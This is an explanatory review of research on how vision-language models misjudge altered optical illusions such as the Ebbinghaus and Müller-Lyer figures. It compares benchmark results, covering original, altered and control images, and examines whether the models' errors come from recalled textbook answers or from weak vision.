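# Vision-Language Models on Optical Illusions, and How Measuring with Code Changes Their Answers

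## Optical illusions, vision-language models and what counts as a wrong answer

An optical illusion is a picture that most people misjudge in a predictable way. A vision-language model is a language model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. When a picture resembles a famous illusion, such a model often gives the answer that is true of the famous version, even if it is false of the picture shown. For example, a drawing contains two orange circles, the left one 100 pixels wide and the right one 90. Large grey circles surround the left one and small grey circles surround the right one, as in the Ebbinghaus illusion. A user asks whether the orange circles are the same size, and the model answers that they are. That is true of the textbook figure, but measuring this drawing with a ruler shows that the left circle is 11% wider.

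### The Ebbinghaus and Müller-Lyer figures

In the genuine Ebbinghaus figure, the two central circles are the same size, but the one surrounded by large circles looks smaller than the one surrounded by small circles. The Illusions Index's *Ebbinghaus Illusion* credits the discovery to the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus and the figure's popularity to Edward Titchener's 1901 English textbook, which is why it is also called "Titchener circles". The central circles are the targets, the parts the question is about, and the surrounding circles are the inducers, the parts that make people misjudge the targets.

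Psychologists measure the effect by asking people to match sizes. In an experiment in *Information processing correlates of a size-contrast illusion*, three observers adjusted a lone circle until it looked as wide as the target. They set it smallest when the target had large inducers, largest when it had small ones, and in between when it had none. With so few observers, only the difference between large and small inducers was statistically significant. *Subjective Size Perception Depends on Central Visual Cortical Magnification in Human V1* covers the same three conditions with 26 participants, who judged each target against a reference of fixed size. The strength of the illusion is the real difference in size needed to make the target and reference look equal.

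The usual label for these effects is "size contrast", which *Effects of cortical distance on the Ebbinghaus and Delboeuf illusions* treats as closer to a description than an explanation. The strength of the illusion also depends on more than inducer size. It is stronger when the ring of inducers is more complete and when the inducers look more like the targets, so two drawings with identical central circles can affect viewers to different degrees.

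The Müller-Lyer figure makes equal lines look unequal, as the Ebbinghaus figure does with circles. Franz Carl Müller-Lyer, a German sociologist, introduced it in 1889. One of its two straight, equal shafts has fins that fold back over it like arrowheads, and the other has fins that spread away from it. The shaft with the spreading fins looks longer, by around 30% for most people according to *The Deceived Brain* (Goriely, 2025). The shafts are the targets and the fins are the inducers, which Goriely calls "modifiers".

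The Ebbinghaus illusion persists even when viewers know about it. The Illusions Index gives the standard explanation that the visual system works largely independently of what the viewer knows, although a 2007 experiment found a weaker effect in people who expected to reach for the discs a moment later. The effect also varies by age, culture and species. Children under seven seem not to experience it, Japanese viewers experience it more strongly than British ones, baboons appear to show no effect and pigeons appear to show the reverse. "What people see" therefore describes a typical adult's perception of the circles, whose actual widths don't depend on the viewer.

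### Two different errors

A model can go wrong on these figures in two ways, and they are easy to confuse.

One way to answer is to report what people see. In an original image, which is a genuine illusion, the targets are physically equal, so the answer "the right one is larger" matches the typical human impression but is false of the picture. Whether that counts as an error depends partly on the question, since "which circle looks larger?" invites exactly this reply. It also depends on what the experimenter wants to measure. Ullman (2024), in *The Illusion-Illusion*, wanted to know whether models respond as people do, so he gave a point for the illusory answer and also for replies such as "the red circle seems bigger, but they are the same". The illusory answer would score zero under a scheme based on the physical facts.

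The other error is to give the remembered answer to a famous illusion when the picture has been altered to make that answer false. An altered image keeps the inducers and changes the targets, as in the drawing with circles of 100 and 90 pixels. "They are equal" is then wrong about the picture, and if the change is big enough for people to notice, it is also hard to defend as a report of human experience. Ullman calls such pictures illusion-illusions. He grants that falling for a real illusion is not embarrassing, because the mistake comes from a visual system that gets most things right. Someone who calls two plainly unequal lines equal because the drawing reminds them of the Müller-Lyer illusion has made a different kind of mistake, and he doubts that a model's version of it is human-like at all. He also argues that the failure should lower our confidence in the model's answer to the original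 illusion, since that answer may have come from a match to familiar pictures too.

In the first case the model reports a difference that does not exist, and in the second it misses one that does. A single "illusion score" can hide which of these errors occurred. Ullman criticizes HallusionBench, an earlier test set that includes both kinds of picture, because a low score on its illusion questions does not easily show whether a model failed on the genuine illusions or the doctored ones.

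### Original, altered and control images

Telling the errors apart also requires control images, which show the same targets with the inducers removed or made ineffective. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) pairs every original and every altered image with its own control. For the orange circles, this gives four pictures, with the following answers to the question "Which circle is larger, or are they the same?"

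| Image | Rings | Left circle | Right circle | Correct answer | A model that always answers "same" is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | present | 100 pixels | 100 pixels | same | right |
| Altered | present | 100 pixels | 90 pixels | left is larger | wrong |
| Control for the original | absent | 100 pixels | 100 pixels | same | right |
| Control for the altered image | absent | 100 pixels | 90 pixels | left is larger | wrong |

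A model can answer "same" on the original image because it compared the circles and found no difference. It can also recognise the figure and repeat what textbooks say about it without comparing anything, or it may be unable to resolve a ten-pixel difference and answer "same" for any two circles of roughly similar size. All three are marked correct. The last two produce a wrong answer on the altered image, and the control, which has no rings, distinguishes between them. If a model answers "left is larger" without the rings and "same" with them, it can evidently detect the difference, so something about the familiar figure must be interfering.

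In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) checked whether each model knew the illusions before they tested it on altered pictures. They asked it to name the illusion and to state the question and correct answer that usually go with it. A model that did not know an illusion was unlikely to be repeating the usual answer.

A model that always answers "same" scores 100% on original images and 0% on altered ones. With equal numbers of each, its average is 50%, which looks like guessing even though its answer never varies. Sun and colleagues therefore report the two scores separately.

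The alteration also has to be large enough for people to notice, because a model shouldn't be faulted for missing a one-pixel difference that people would miss too. Sun and colleagues drew each altered image at several strengths and collected human judgements on some of them to find the strength at which people notice the change about 95% of the time. *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (Watanabe, 2026) includes a real 10% difference in some of its control images to check that the models could detect differences in the property being tested.

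The placement of the rings also affects how answers can be interpreted. In the opening example, the large circles surround the larger target, so the illusion works against the real difference, and a human viewer may well see the two targets as closer in size than they are. The Müller-Lyer illusion could even reverse the difference. If Goriely's 30% is about right, an arrowhead shaft drawn 10% longer than its partner would still look shorter to most people. Swapping the rings, so that small circles surround the larger target, makes the illusion exaggerate the real difference. "Same" then fits neither the picture nor how people see it, but "left is larger" becomes less informative, because the rings alone could produce that answer. A test of models that uses only one layout therefore leaves some answers open to two interpretations. Research on human vision has long used both layouts. The Ebbinghaus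 task in *Sex, symptom, and premorbid social functioning associated with perceptual organization dysfunction* pairs a 100-pixel circle with one that differs by 2, 6, 10, 14 or 18 pixels, and shows the pair with helpful rings, with misleading rings and with no rings.

### How a model gets from an image to an answer

The details differ between models, but the route usually has four steps.

1. **Resizing.** The service shrinks an image that exceeds the model's limits. Anthropic's *Vision*, the developer guide for the Claude models, gives the example of a picture of 3,840 by 2,160 pixels, which becomes 1,456 by 819 on models with the standard limit. Circles of 100 and 90 pixels would come out at about 38 and 34. A picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels stays as it is.
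2. **Patches.** The software divides the image into small squares. These measure 28 by 28 pixels for Claude, and 32 by 32 for GPT-6 Astra and several other models from OpenAI. At 28 pixels to a patch, the larger orange circle is about 3.6 patches wide and the smaller one about 3.2.
3. **Image encoder.** A neural network turns the patches into vectors, that is, lists of numbers that describe what each region contains. Many models then merge neighbouring vectors to save computation. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL compresses each block of two by two into one, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). Google's Gemma 3 goes further. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how it cuts an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches and averages them down to 256 vectors, so that each vector stands for a square 56 pixels wide.
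4. **Language model.** The vectors enter the same sequence as the words of the question. As *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains for Qwen2.5-VL, the language model handles them like any other item in its input. It then produces the answer piece by piece, drawing on the image, on the question and on whatever it learned in training.

The language model receives a circle's width only as a pattern spread over a few vectors, alongside much stronger signs that the image is an Ebbinghaus figure. No part of the system counts the pixels across the circle. Anthropic describes Claude's estimates of position as approximate, and OpenAI lists precise spatial localization among its models' weaknesses.

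Coarse vision from the patches cannot fully explain why a model calls unequal circles equal. In October 2026, Watanabe showed Claude Sonnet 5.5 control images with a real 10% difference in size, and the model picked the correct side in at least 99% of calls. Enough information about size got through the four steps, at least in those pictures.

### What running code adds

Some services let the model use tools. In a tool call, the model writes a request, in this case a short program, and separate software runs it. The output returns to the conversation as text, and the model continues from there. A program can read the colour value of every pixel in the image, so it can measure the width of an orange circle by counting pixels.

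A model can run code without measuring the objects in an image. In an example from *Gemini Code Execution* (2025), a user asks Google's Gemini to count the wrenches on a pegboard and show the region it is analysing. The model writes a Python program that measures the photograph's width and height, but it enters the wrenches' positions as fixed numbers based on its own impression of the image. A program written that way for the orange circles could report two equal widths without measuring either circle. Its output would be evidence about the circles only if the program found their edges in the pixel values.

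The program and the model may also use different versions of the picture, since the program can read the full-sized file while the model received the resized one. For this reason, Anthropic tells developers to rescale Claude's coordinates or to resize the image themselves before uploading it.

How long a measurement remains available depends on where it is stored. A session is one conversation, and the model can read its text and images until the session ends. Watanabe started a new session for each of his 460,800 calls, so no answer could draw on an earlier one. Saved memory is text that a service keeps from earlier sessions and gives to the model in later ones. The weights are the numbers the model learned in training, and a conversation does not change them.

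## Tests in which models call unequal circles equal

### Edited illusions in 2023 and 2024

For *HallusionBench*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2023) took pictures from the internet, edited many of them by hand, and asked models the same yes-or-no questions about both versions. The 1,129 questions cover topics including maps, charts, geometry and video. Illusions account for 144 of them, half about original images and half about edited ones. One of the illusion questions is "Is the right orange circle the same size as the left orange circle?"

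The study covers 15 models but looks most closely at OpenAI's GPT-4V and the open model LLaVA-1.5. GPT-4V recognised the illusions and knew their names but failed on the edited versions. LLaVA-1.5 did badly on both the original and edited versions, which suggests weak vision more than a strong memory. Across all topics, not just illusions, human graders marked 38% of GPT-4V's answers about edited images correct, compared with 80% of its answers to the questions that Guan and colleagues class as easy. Illusions, mathematics and video were the hardest topics.

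Guan and colleagues also sorted the errors by cause. If a model answers correctly about the original image and then gives the same answer, now wrong, about the edited one, they attribute the error to what the model remembers. GPT-4V did this on the Chubb illusion, in which a patch of texture seems to lose contrast against a busier background. If the model is already wrong or unsure about the original, they attribute the error to its vision.

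This rule can wrongly count a habit of answering "yes" as evidence of memory. Across the whole test, LLaVA-1.5 answered "yes" 27 percentage points more often than was correct. When asked whether two circles are the same size, a model with that habit would say "yes" even if it had not memorized the illusion.

Ullman's wording avoids this problem. He asked "Which is bigger, the blue circle or the red circle?", so a model that called the circles equal had to give an answer that the question did not offer. In December 2024 he tested eight models on ten illusions, each with an altered version and nearly all with a simplified control. The alterations were large. The shafts in his altered Müller-Lyer figure have radically different lengths. His altered grid contains real grey blobs in place of the faint illusory ones that people see in the genuine illusion. He replaced the drawing that people can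 see as either a duck or a rabbit with an ordinary duck.

GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini Pro were the best at recognising the genuine illusions, but they also treated most of the altered images as illusions. The other five models, including LLaVA-1.5, did poorly on genuine, altered and control images, so their occasional successes on altered images mean little.

Ullman then repeated the test, adding the words "In the following visual illusion" before each question. GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini Pro reported all or nearly all of the altered images as illusions, and they also did much worse on the controls. The added words are false for the altered images, so some of the extra errors may come from following the prompt rather than from recalling a famous figure. That can't explain the first-round errors, because those questions did not mention an illusion.

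Even without the added words, the three leading models described some of the plain control images as illusions. For instance, when asked whether a few horizontal lines were crooked or straight, a model might explain an illusion that the picture did not contain. Ullman had not expected this. Because the models also made the error on control images, the controls don't show which part of an image triggers it.

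### Accuracy near 50% on six illusions

Vo and colleagues measured the error in 2025. They drew their pictures with code adapted from Pyllusion, a program that builds an illusion from two settings. One controls how strongly the inducers mislead people, and the other sets the real difference between the targets. They made that difference large enough in the altered images for people to notice easily.

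The tests used the Ebbinghaus and Müller-Lyer figures and four others. In the Ponzo illusion, two equal bars lie between converging lines and one looks longer. In the vertical–horizontal illusion, the upright of a T looks longer than a crossbar of the same length. In the Zöllner illusion, parallel lines crossed by short slanted strokes look tilted. In the Poggendorff illusion, a rectangle covers the middle of a straight diagonal line, and the two visible parts look misaligned.

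Five of the figures have twelve original and twelve altered drawings each, and the vertical–horizontal figure has six of each, for a total of 132 drawings. Vo and colleagues rendered every drawing at three sizes, which made 396 images, half of them altered. They asked two versions of the same question about each image, such as "Are the two red circles equal in size?" and "Do the two red circles have the same size?" Each model therefore received 396 questions about original images and 396 about altered ones.

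All five models in the main experiment could name the illusions and state the usual question and answer for each. The table below shows their accuracy in per cent. The last column is calculated from the accuracy on altered images, assuming every reply was "yes" or "no".

| Model | Correct on original images | Correct on altered images | Average | "Yes" to altered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.2 | 26.5 | 49.8 | 73.5 |
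| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 42.7 | 65.9 | 54.3 | 34.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 92.2 | 5.1 | 48.6 | 94.9 |
| o3 | 91.7 | 9.1 | 50.4 | 90.9 |
| o4-mini | 90.4 | 12.1 | 51.3 | 87.9 |
| Mean | 78.0 | 23.7 | 50.9 | 76.3 |

GPT-4.1 got about 20 of its 396 questions on altered images right. Its average of 48.6% hides this.

On a balanced test like this one, any model whose answers don't depend on the picture averages 50%, including one that always gives the remembered answer. If a model answers "yes" with the same frequency *p* to every image, it gets a share *p* of the original images right and a share 1 − *p* of the altered ones. The average is (*p* + 1 − *p*) / 2, or 50%, whether the model always answers "yes" (*p* = 100%) or guesses at random (*p* = 50%).

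To beat 50%, a model has to answer "yes" more often when the targets are equal than when they are not. Its accuracy exceeds 50% by half of that gap. The gap is slightly negative for GPT-4.1, which answered "yes" to 92.2% of the original images and 94.9% of the altered ones. It is below one point for Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, and 2.5 points for o4-mini. On this evidence, whether the targets were actually equal had almost no effect on these four models' answers.

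Claude Sonnet 3.7 is the exception, with 65.9% correct on altered images. But it also answered "no" to 57% of the original images, where the targets were equal, so most of its success on altered images comes from answering "no" more often in general. Its "no" rates on the two sets differed by 8.6 points, the largest gap of the five models but still small.

Vo and colleagues write that the models gave the well-known answer to altered images 78.02% of the time. In their table, 78.02% is the accuracy on original images. The accuracy on altered images, 23.74%, implies that the models gave the well-known answer to those images 76.26% of the time.

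These results pool six illusions that may not all work the same way. Vo and colleagues note that the vertical–horizontal figure misled the models much as it misleads people. The models called its equal lines unequal and gave the same answer for the altered version, where it was correct. That figure supplies 36 of the 396 questions on altered images, or 9.09%, which is exactly o3's score. o3 would get this score if it answered "no" to every altered vertical–horizontal figure and missed every real difference in the other five illusions, including the Ebbinghaus circles, though the match could be a coincidence.

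Newer and more specialised models did no better on average. GPT-5 scored 48.5% on the illusions and xAI's Grok 4 scored 51.4%. In the same benchmark, GPT-5 counted the pieces on altered chessboards correctly 85% of the time, against 44% for o4-mini, but that improvement did not carry over to illusions. Four open models from the Pixtral and Qwen families scored between 51% and 55%. Training in pointing at objects made three models much better at counting, but they scored between 50% and 56% on the illusions. These averages don't distinguish models that repeated the textbook answer from models that guessed.

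The illusions are one of seven tasks in the benchmark. In the other six, a model counts things in a familiar picture with one detail changed, such as the legs of a five-legged puma or the stripes in a four-striped Adidas logo. The five main models counted the animals' legs correctly about 2% of the time and averaged 17% accuracy across all seven tasks. The illusions look like the easiest task only because they use yes-or-no questions. A model that ignores the picture still gets half of a balanced set of these right, but almost none of the questions that ask for a number.

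Chance variation between runs does not explain the errors. Vo and colleagues ran the whole benchmark five times with o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and on average 93% of the answers to a question matched the most common one. The two models reported an average confidence of 91%. Image size also made little difference.

They also ran a test similar to Ullman's announcement, writing the name of each picture's subject above it, such as "Ebbinghaus illusion". Average accuracy over the seven tasks fell from 17.1% to 12.6%, with the largest drops for o3 and o4-mini. Unlike Ullman's added words, such a title includes no claim about the sizes of the circles, but it makes the famous figure harder to overlook.

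### Three possible answers and a comparison with people

In the illusion task of Vo and colleagues, "yes" is the textbook answer to all six figures, so a habit of answering "yes" again can't be distinguished from a memory of the textbook answer. Shinozaki, Doi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features*, offered three answers: the left circle is bigger, the right one is bigger, or both are the same size. They also tested people. They regard Ullman's study as inconclusive partly because he had no data from human participants and interpreted the open-ended replies on his own.

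The FILM dataset has 28 genuine illusions, 28 altered ones called "fake", and 56 controls without inducers. In the altered Ebbinghaus figure, small circles surround the larger target, so the answer "both are the same size" is wrong and also doesn't match what people see.

Fifty-two people judged a selection of 68 images. Their most common answer was right for every altered image and every control. Only 29% of the participants saw the illusory difference between the lines in the genuine Ponzo figure, so Shinozaki and colleagues removed that figure from the set, leaving 14 types of illusion.

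For each picture, the models answered a physical question, such as which red circle is bigger, and an appearance question, such as which one appears bigger. On the genuine illusions, GPT-4o got both right 75% of the time, Claude 3.5 61%, and people 62.5%, so these two models seemed to understand illusions about as well as people do. Two versions of LLaVA-NeXT, an open model, scored at most 11% and were not tested on the altered images.

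Shinozaki and colleagues then took the genuine illusions on which a model had answered both questions correctly, 21 for GPT-4o and 17 for Claude 3.5, and looked at its answers to their altered partners. GPT-4o answered the physical question correctly for 3 of the 21 altered pictures, and Claude 3.5 for none of the 17. Both models usually repeated the answers that fit the genuine illusion, saying that the circles are the same size and that one appears bigger.

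This way of choosing pictures keeps the cases in which a model has already answered "the same" to the genuine figure, and a model that favors that answer will tend to repeat it for the altered one. The results therefore measure how often a model that is right about a genuine illusion is wrong about its altered version, rather than the error rate for altered images in general.

When the inducers were removed in the control pictures, GPT-4o went from 3 to 11 correct answers out of 21 on the physical question, so the familiar surroundings caused many of its errors. Claude 3.5 improved only from 0 to 2 out of 17. It missed the difference even when nothing in the picture resembled a famous illusion, so memory of that illusion is a poor explanation for its errors. Shinozaki and colleagues suggest that the models may generally tend to call similar shapes the same. This tendency may also explain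 some of GPT-4o's errors, since it failed on almost half of the control pictures.

The instructions may have contributed to these errors. They told the models to judge the actual features "regardless of how it appears subjectively to you". That wording suggests that appearance and fact will differ, and Ullman had found that models do worse when told that an image is an illusion. People read the same instructions and were not misled by them. Shinozaki and colleagues also tried adding a worked example and, separately, a structured self-check, but neither helped much. GPT-4o got both questions right on at most 21% of the altered images, and Claude 3.5 on at most 11%.

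### Familiar things with one detail changed

In *Seeing Is Believing?*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested more than 20 models on a wider range of pictures. Their benchmark, VIA-Bench, has 1,004 multiple-choice questions about colour, motion, geometric and other illusions. It also covers what they call visual anomalies, such as a hand with six fingers. People averaged 93.3%, and the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, averaged 69.2%.

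VIA-Bench does not pair each genuine illusion with an altered version, so its overall score can't show how often models give the remembered answer. The contrast between two of its categories is more useful. These are the percentages of correct answers when a program extracted the chosen option from each reply:

| | Geometric and spatial illusions | Visual anomalies |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 29.6 | 28.5 |
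| GPT-4 Turbo, without the image | 61.1 | 2.9 |
| o4-mini | 97.2 | 24.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.2 | 43.5 |
| People | 98.8 | 87.5 |

On geometric illusions, o4-mini does nearly as well as people, but it got only 12% right on the altered illusions of Vo and colleagues. A result from GPT-4 Turbo helps explain the difference. It answered 61% of the geometric questions correctly without seeing any pictures. Models can evidently guess many of the answers from the wording and general knowledge, perhaps because the usual answer to a question about an illusion is often right. A high score on geometric illusions is therefore weak evidence that a model compares the shapes in front of it.

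An anomaly is closer to an altered illusion, since the usual answer is wrong. Without the images, GPT-4 Turbo scored far below random choice on anomalies. A model that picks whatever is normally true would score this low, but GPT-4 Turbo could also have lost points by choosing "Not sure", which is an option on every question and never counts as correct. With the images, o4-mini still scored slightly below random choice, and even Gemini 3 Pro missed more than half of the anomalies.

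Asking for step-by-step reasoning did not help. Hou and colleagues tried two such prompts with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and its benchmark average fell from 55.0% to 54.9% with one and to 54.3% with the other.

### Models released in 2026

The error was still common in the models that Sun and colleagues tested for their January 2026 paper. On the Müller-Lyer figure, the accuracy of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 99% lower on altered images than on the originals. But Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, got 96% of the altered Ebbinghaus figures right, while the larger Claude models got between 0% and 29%.

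Watanabe tested more recent models, but only two, both from Anthropic. One was Claude Sonnet 5.5. He mainly measured how strongly the models' answers follow a genuine illusion, not how often they overlook a real difference in a familiar figure. Some of his results resemble what Ullman found in 2024. For several figures, the models gave the same answers to the genuine illusion and to a control that doesn't produce the illusion in people. One of these was the Kanizsa figure, in which separate fragments give the impression of a complete triangle. The models' reports of an illusion there can't have depended on the feature that produces it in people.

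None of these experiments tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4, so their percentages don't show how often current models make this error. Earlier progress is a poor guide to the current rate, because GPT-5 got much better at altered chessboards but stayed at chance on illusions, and the smallest Claude 4.5 model did best on the Ebbinghaus figure.

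## Why the model repeats the remembered answer

A model that calls two unequal circles equal may be recalling the textbook answer, failing to see the difference, or calling any two similar shapes the same. To tell these causes apart, Sun and colleagues built VI-Probe, a benchmark of 27 illusions, and used it to test 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba. Their paper appeared at the computer vision conference CVPR in June 2026.

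### How VI-Probe works

Eleven of the illusions concern size or length, seven concern colour or brightness, and nine concern whether lines are straight, parallel or aligned. A program uses each classic figure to draw originals that differ in irrelevant ways, such as the colour of the circles. It then makes ten versions of each original, each altered by a different amount, for example by changing the ratio between the targets' sizes. The benchmark has 870 originals, and every original and altered image has its own control.

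The models answered two opposite questions about each image, such as "Are the lines the same length?" and "Are the lines different in length?" In the main results, an image counts as correct only if both answers are right. A model that always says "yes" therefore scores zero on every kind of image, so a habit of saying "yes" can't be mistaken for a memory of the textbook answer.

The paired questions also give four measures of consistency. Let *a*₁ be the model's answer to the "same" question and *a*₂ its answer to the "different" question, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The correct answers, *y*₁ and *y*₂, are always opposites.

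| Measure | Pairs of answers it counts | Definition | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polarity-flip consistency (PFC) | opposite answers, right or wrong | *a*₂ = 1 − *a*₁ | 92.32% |
| Polarity-flip accuracy (PFA) | both answers right | *a*₁ = *y*₁ and *a*₂ = *y*₂ | 61.24% |
| Coherent but wrong (CbW) | opposite answers, both wrong | PFC − PFA | 31.08% |
| Template fixation index (TFI) | the same answer twice | *a*₂ = *a*₁ | 7.68% |

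In most of its errors, GPT-5 answered the two opposite questions consistently but was wrong about the picture both times. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the smallest Qwen model in the test, gave the same answer to both questions 46.82% of the time, for instance "no" to "same" and "no" to "different". Such contradictions lose a model many points regardless of its vision or memory.

### The illusion multiplier

A drop in accuracy from original to altered images could come from the familiar figure or from a difference that is hard to see. Sun and colleagues compare it with the drop on the controls, where only the second cause should operate. They call the ratio of the two the illusion multiplier, *R*:

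*R* = |accuracy on originals − accuracy on altered images| / (|accuracy on controls for originals − accuracy on controls for altered images| + 0.001)

The 0.001 prevents division by zero and barely affects the result.

GPT-5's accuracy falls 87.27 points, from 91.72% on original illusions to 4.45% on altered ones. On the controls, it falls 44.31 points, from 96.55% to 52.24%. Its multiplier is 87.27 / 44.31 = 1.97, so changing the targets reduced its accuracy about twice as much when the inducers were present.

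Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rises 5.14 points on illusions, from 45.52% to 50.66%, and falls 22.24 points on controls, from 83.79% to 61.55%. Its multiplier is 5.14 / 22.24 = 0.23.

The table gives the accuracy of seven of the 15 models in per cent, with the diagnosis that Sun and colleagues draw.

| Model | Originals | Altered | Controls for originals | Controls for altered | *R* | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
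| GPT-5 | 91.72 | 4.45 | 96.55 | 52.24 | 1.97 | memory override |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.52 | 20.90 | 92.07 | 50.17 | 1.30 | memory override |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.93 | 27.55 | 88.97 | 49.17 | 1.01 | competition |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 77.93 | 15.55 | 89.31 | 24.17 | 0.96 | weak vision |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.52 | 50.66 | 83.79 | 61.55 | 0.23 | relies on the picture |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22.41 | 14.07 | 74.48 | 10.72 | 0.13 | weak vision |
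| GPT-5 Nano | 46.21 | 47.41 | 55.86 | 66.14 | 0.12 | weak vision |

"Memory override" means that the model answers from its memory of the famous figure instead of from what the picture shows. Sun and colleagues infer it when the multiplier, *R*, is well above 1. When *R* is close to 1, they describe perception and memory as competing, with neither fully determining the answer. When *R* is below 1, they usually attribute the result to weak vision, because a model that misses differences between plain circles already has low accuracy, and the inducers can't lower it much further.

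### What the multiplier can't show

The multiplier compares four accuracy scores. It does not observe memory or perception, and the diagnoses need more than the ratio supplies.

Sun and colleagues give different diagnoses to models with similar multipliers. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen2.5-VL-3B both score far below 1, but they credit Haiku with "perception-first processing" and attribute the small Qwen model's result to weak vision. They attribute Claude Opus 4.1's score of 1.01 to competition, but Qwen3-VL-32B's 0.96 to weak vision. *R* doesn't justify these distinctions, though the accuracy scores may.

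The formula also discards the direction of each change. In a supplementary test on size illusions, Sun and colleagues found that the older GPT-4o mini got 19.83% of the original images right and 66.94% of the altered ones, where the textbook answer is false. Its multiplier is still 1.15, which is supposed to indicate memory override.

GPT-5's failures may not all come from remembering famous illusions. It failed on 95.55% of the altered illusions and 47.76% of the altered controls, which contain no inducers and resemble no famous illusion. Removing the inducers therefore eliminated about half of its failures. The other half could come from differences too small for the model to see, or from the general tendency to call similar shapes the same that Shinozaki and colleagues suggested.

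The plain averages are useful here because a model whose answers don't depend on the targets can't average more than 50%, on either single or paired questions. On paired questions, it averages less than 50% if it sometimes contradicts itself.

All 15 models average below 50% on illusions, and all but Qwen2.5-VL-3B average above 50% on controls. So nearly all the models used the real difference between the targets when the inducers were absent, but on average none showed any sign of using it when the inducers were present.

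GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 have the same average on illusions, 48.09%, and both do well on controls, at 74.40% and 72.67% respectively. With the inducers in place, Haiku was no better than GPT-5 at telling equal targets from unequal ones. GPT-5 gave the textbook answer nearly every time and Haiku did not, but this difference is no reason to think that Haiku perceived the images more accurately.

Memory can explain why GPT-5 favours the textbook answer, but it is less clear whether memory also explains why both models stop using the size difference between the targets. Removing the rings removes the resemblance to the Ebbinghaus figure, but it also removes a lot of clutter around the targets. VI-Probe has no control with equally crowded but unfamiliar surroundings, which would separate the effects of familiarity and clutter.

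### Circles and lines taken separately

The multipliers in the main table pool 27 illusions. For the Ebbinghaus figure alone, the supplement gives these percentages, and its last column comes from pictures that show the rings without the central circles:

| Model | Originals | Altered | Controls for altered | "Same" with no central circles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100 | 0 | 83 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 | 0 | 71 | 18 |
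| Claude Opus 4.1 | 100 | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82 | 29 | 93 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 96 | 95 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 100 | 6 | 16 | 0 |

The scores on originals for this figure are all multiples of one eleventh, so they probably come from 11 drawings. Even so, the contrast for GPT-5 is much larger than in the pooled results. It detected the difference between the circles in 83% of the altered controls and in none of the altered pictures with rings.

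Claude Opus 4.1 behaved almost identically, although its pooled result is the paper's example of competition. Its multiplier on this figure alone is about 5, close to GPT-5's 5.9. On the Müller-Lyer figure, Opus got 3% of the altered images and 88% of their controls right, which gives a multiplier of about 8, compared with 2.2 for GPT-5. Giving the whole model a single diagnosis hides the fact that it failed on the two best-known figures as completely as GPT-5 did.

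Claude Haiku 4.5 got 96% of the altered Ebbinghaus figures right but none of the originals. It said the circles differed in size whenever there were rings around them, even when the circles were the same size, so its high score on the altered figures doesn't show that it compared the circles.

Some exceptions go in the other direction. Qwen3-VL-235B, the largest Qwen model tested, got every original Müller-Lyer figure right and 99% of the altered ones, so its answers on that illusion did follow the lengths of the lines. But it scored zero on altered Ebbinghaus figures.

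The pictures without central circles are the most direct behavioural evidence for recall. Sun and colleagues asked the usual question about the two orange circles, and GPT-5 gave the textbook answer every time, even though there were no orange circles to compare. The prompt asked for written reasoning followed by a final yes or no, so a model could point out the missing circles in its reasoning but could reflect this only indirectly in its final answers, for example by answering "no" to both questions. That would score zero, as the Claude and Qwen models did. But Opus also failed on every altered image, so a model can miss the change in the full figure without giving the textbook answer when shown only the rings.

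The matching Müller-Lyer test, with fins but no shafts, is weaker evidence because the fins still mark out two distances that a model could judge to be equal.

### Strength of the alteration and the human threshold

Pooling results from all ten strengths mixes obvious changes with subtle ones, so Sun and colleagues plotted accuracy against strength. Their description of the curves contradicts itself. They write that as the change gets stronger, GPT-5's accuracy on altered controls falls from 70% to 25%, its accuracy on altered illusions stays between 0% and 5%, and the gap between the two stays at about 62 points. But when accuracy on the controls is 25%, the gap can be at most 25 points. The gap in the main table, averaged over all ten strengths, is 47.79 points.

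In another passage, OpenAI's leading models score 45–55% on illusions altered at half strength, which also conflicts with GPT-5's 0–5%. Accuracy on the controls falls as the change gets stronger, which is odd too, because a larger difference between two lone circles should be easier to see. Until someone resolves these conflicts, the averages are safer to use than the curves.

The same problem affects the comparison with the human threshold, the strength at which people notice the change about 95% of the time. Sun and colleagues report that most models fail on illusions with changes below this threshold but do reasonably well on controls with equally strong changes, and they conclude that the models retrieve a stored answer. However, cases above the threshold are more informative, and the main table doesn't list them separately. Some of GPT-5's misses on controls may involve differences that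 many people would also overlook.

### The training-data explanation

If models do recall the textbook answer, they presumably learned it from their training data. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer*, propose that nearly all the illusion pictures a model sees in training are genuine illusions, with captions explaining that the shapes are really equal or the lines really straight. Pictures that look like an illusion but aren't one are almost absent from public data. A model can then learn that anything resembling an Ebbinghaus figure has equal circles, because this is almost always true of the pictures it was trained on.

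Wang and Wang worked mainly with Google's Gemini Flash models, on pictures from a competition based on VI-Probe. Without tools, the models were nearly perfect on genuine illusions and well below chance on altered ones, as the explanation predicts. Wang and Wang present the explanation as a hypothesis, because they did not count the pictures in any training set or test it directly by retraining a model with altered illusions added. They recommend adding such pictures.

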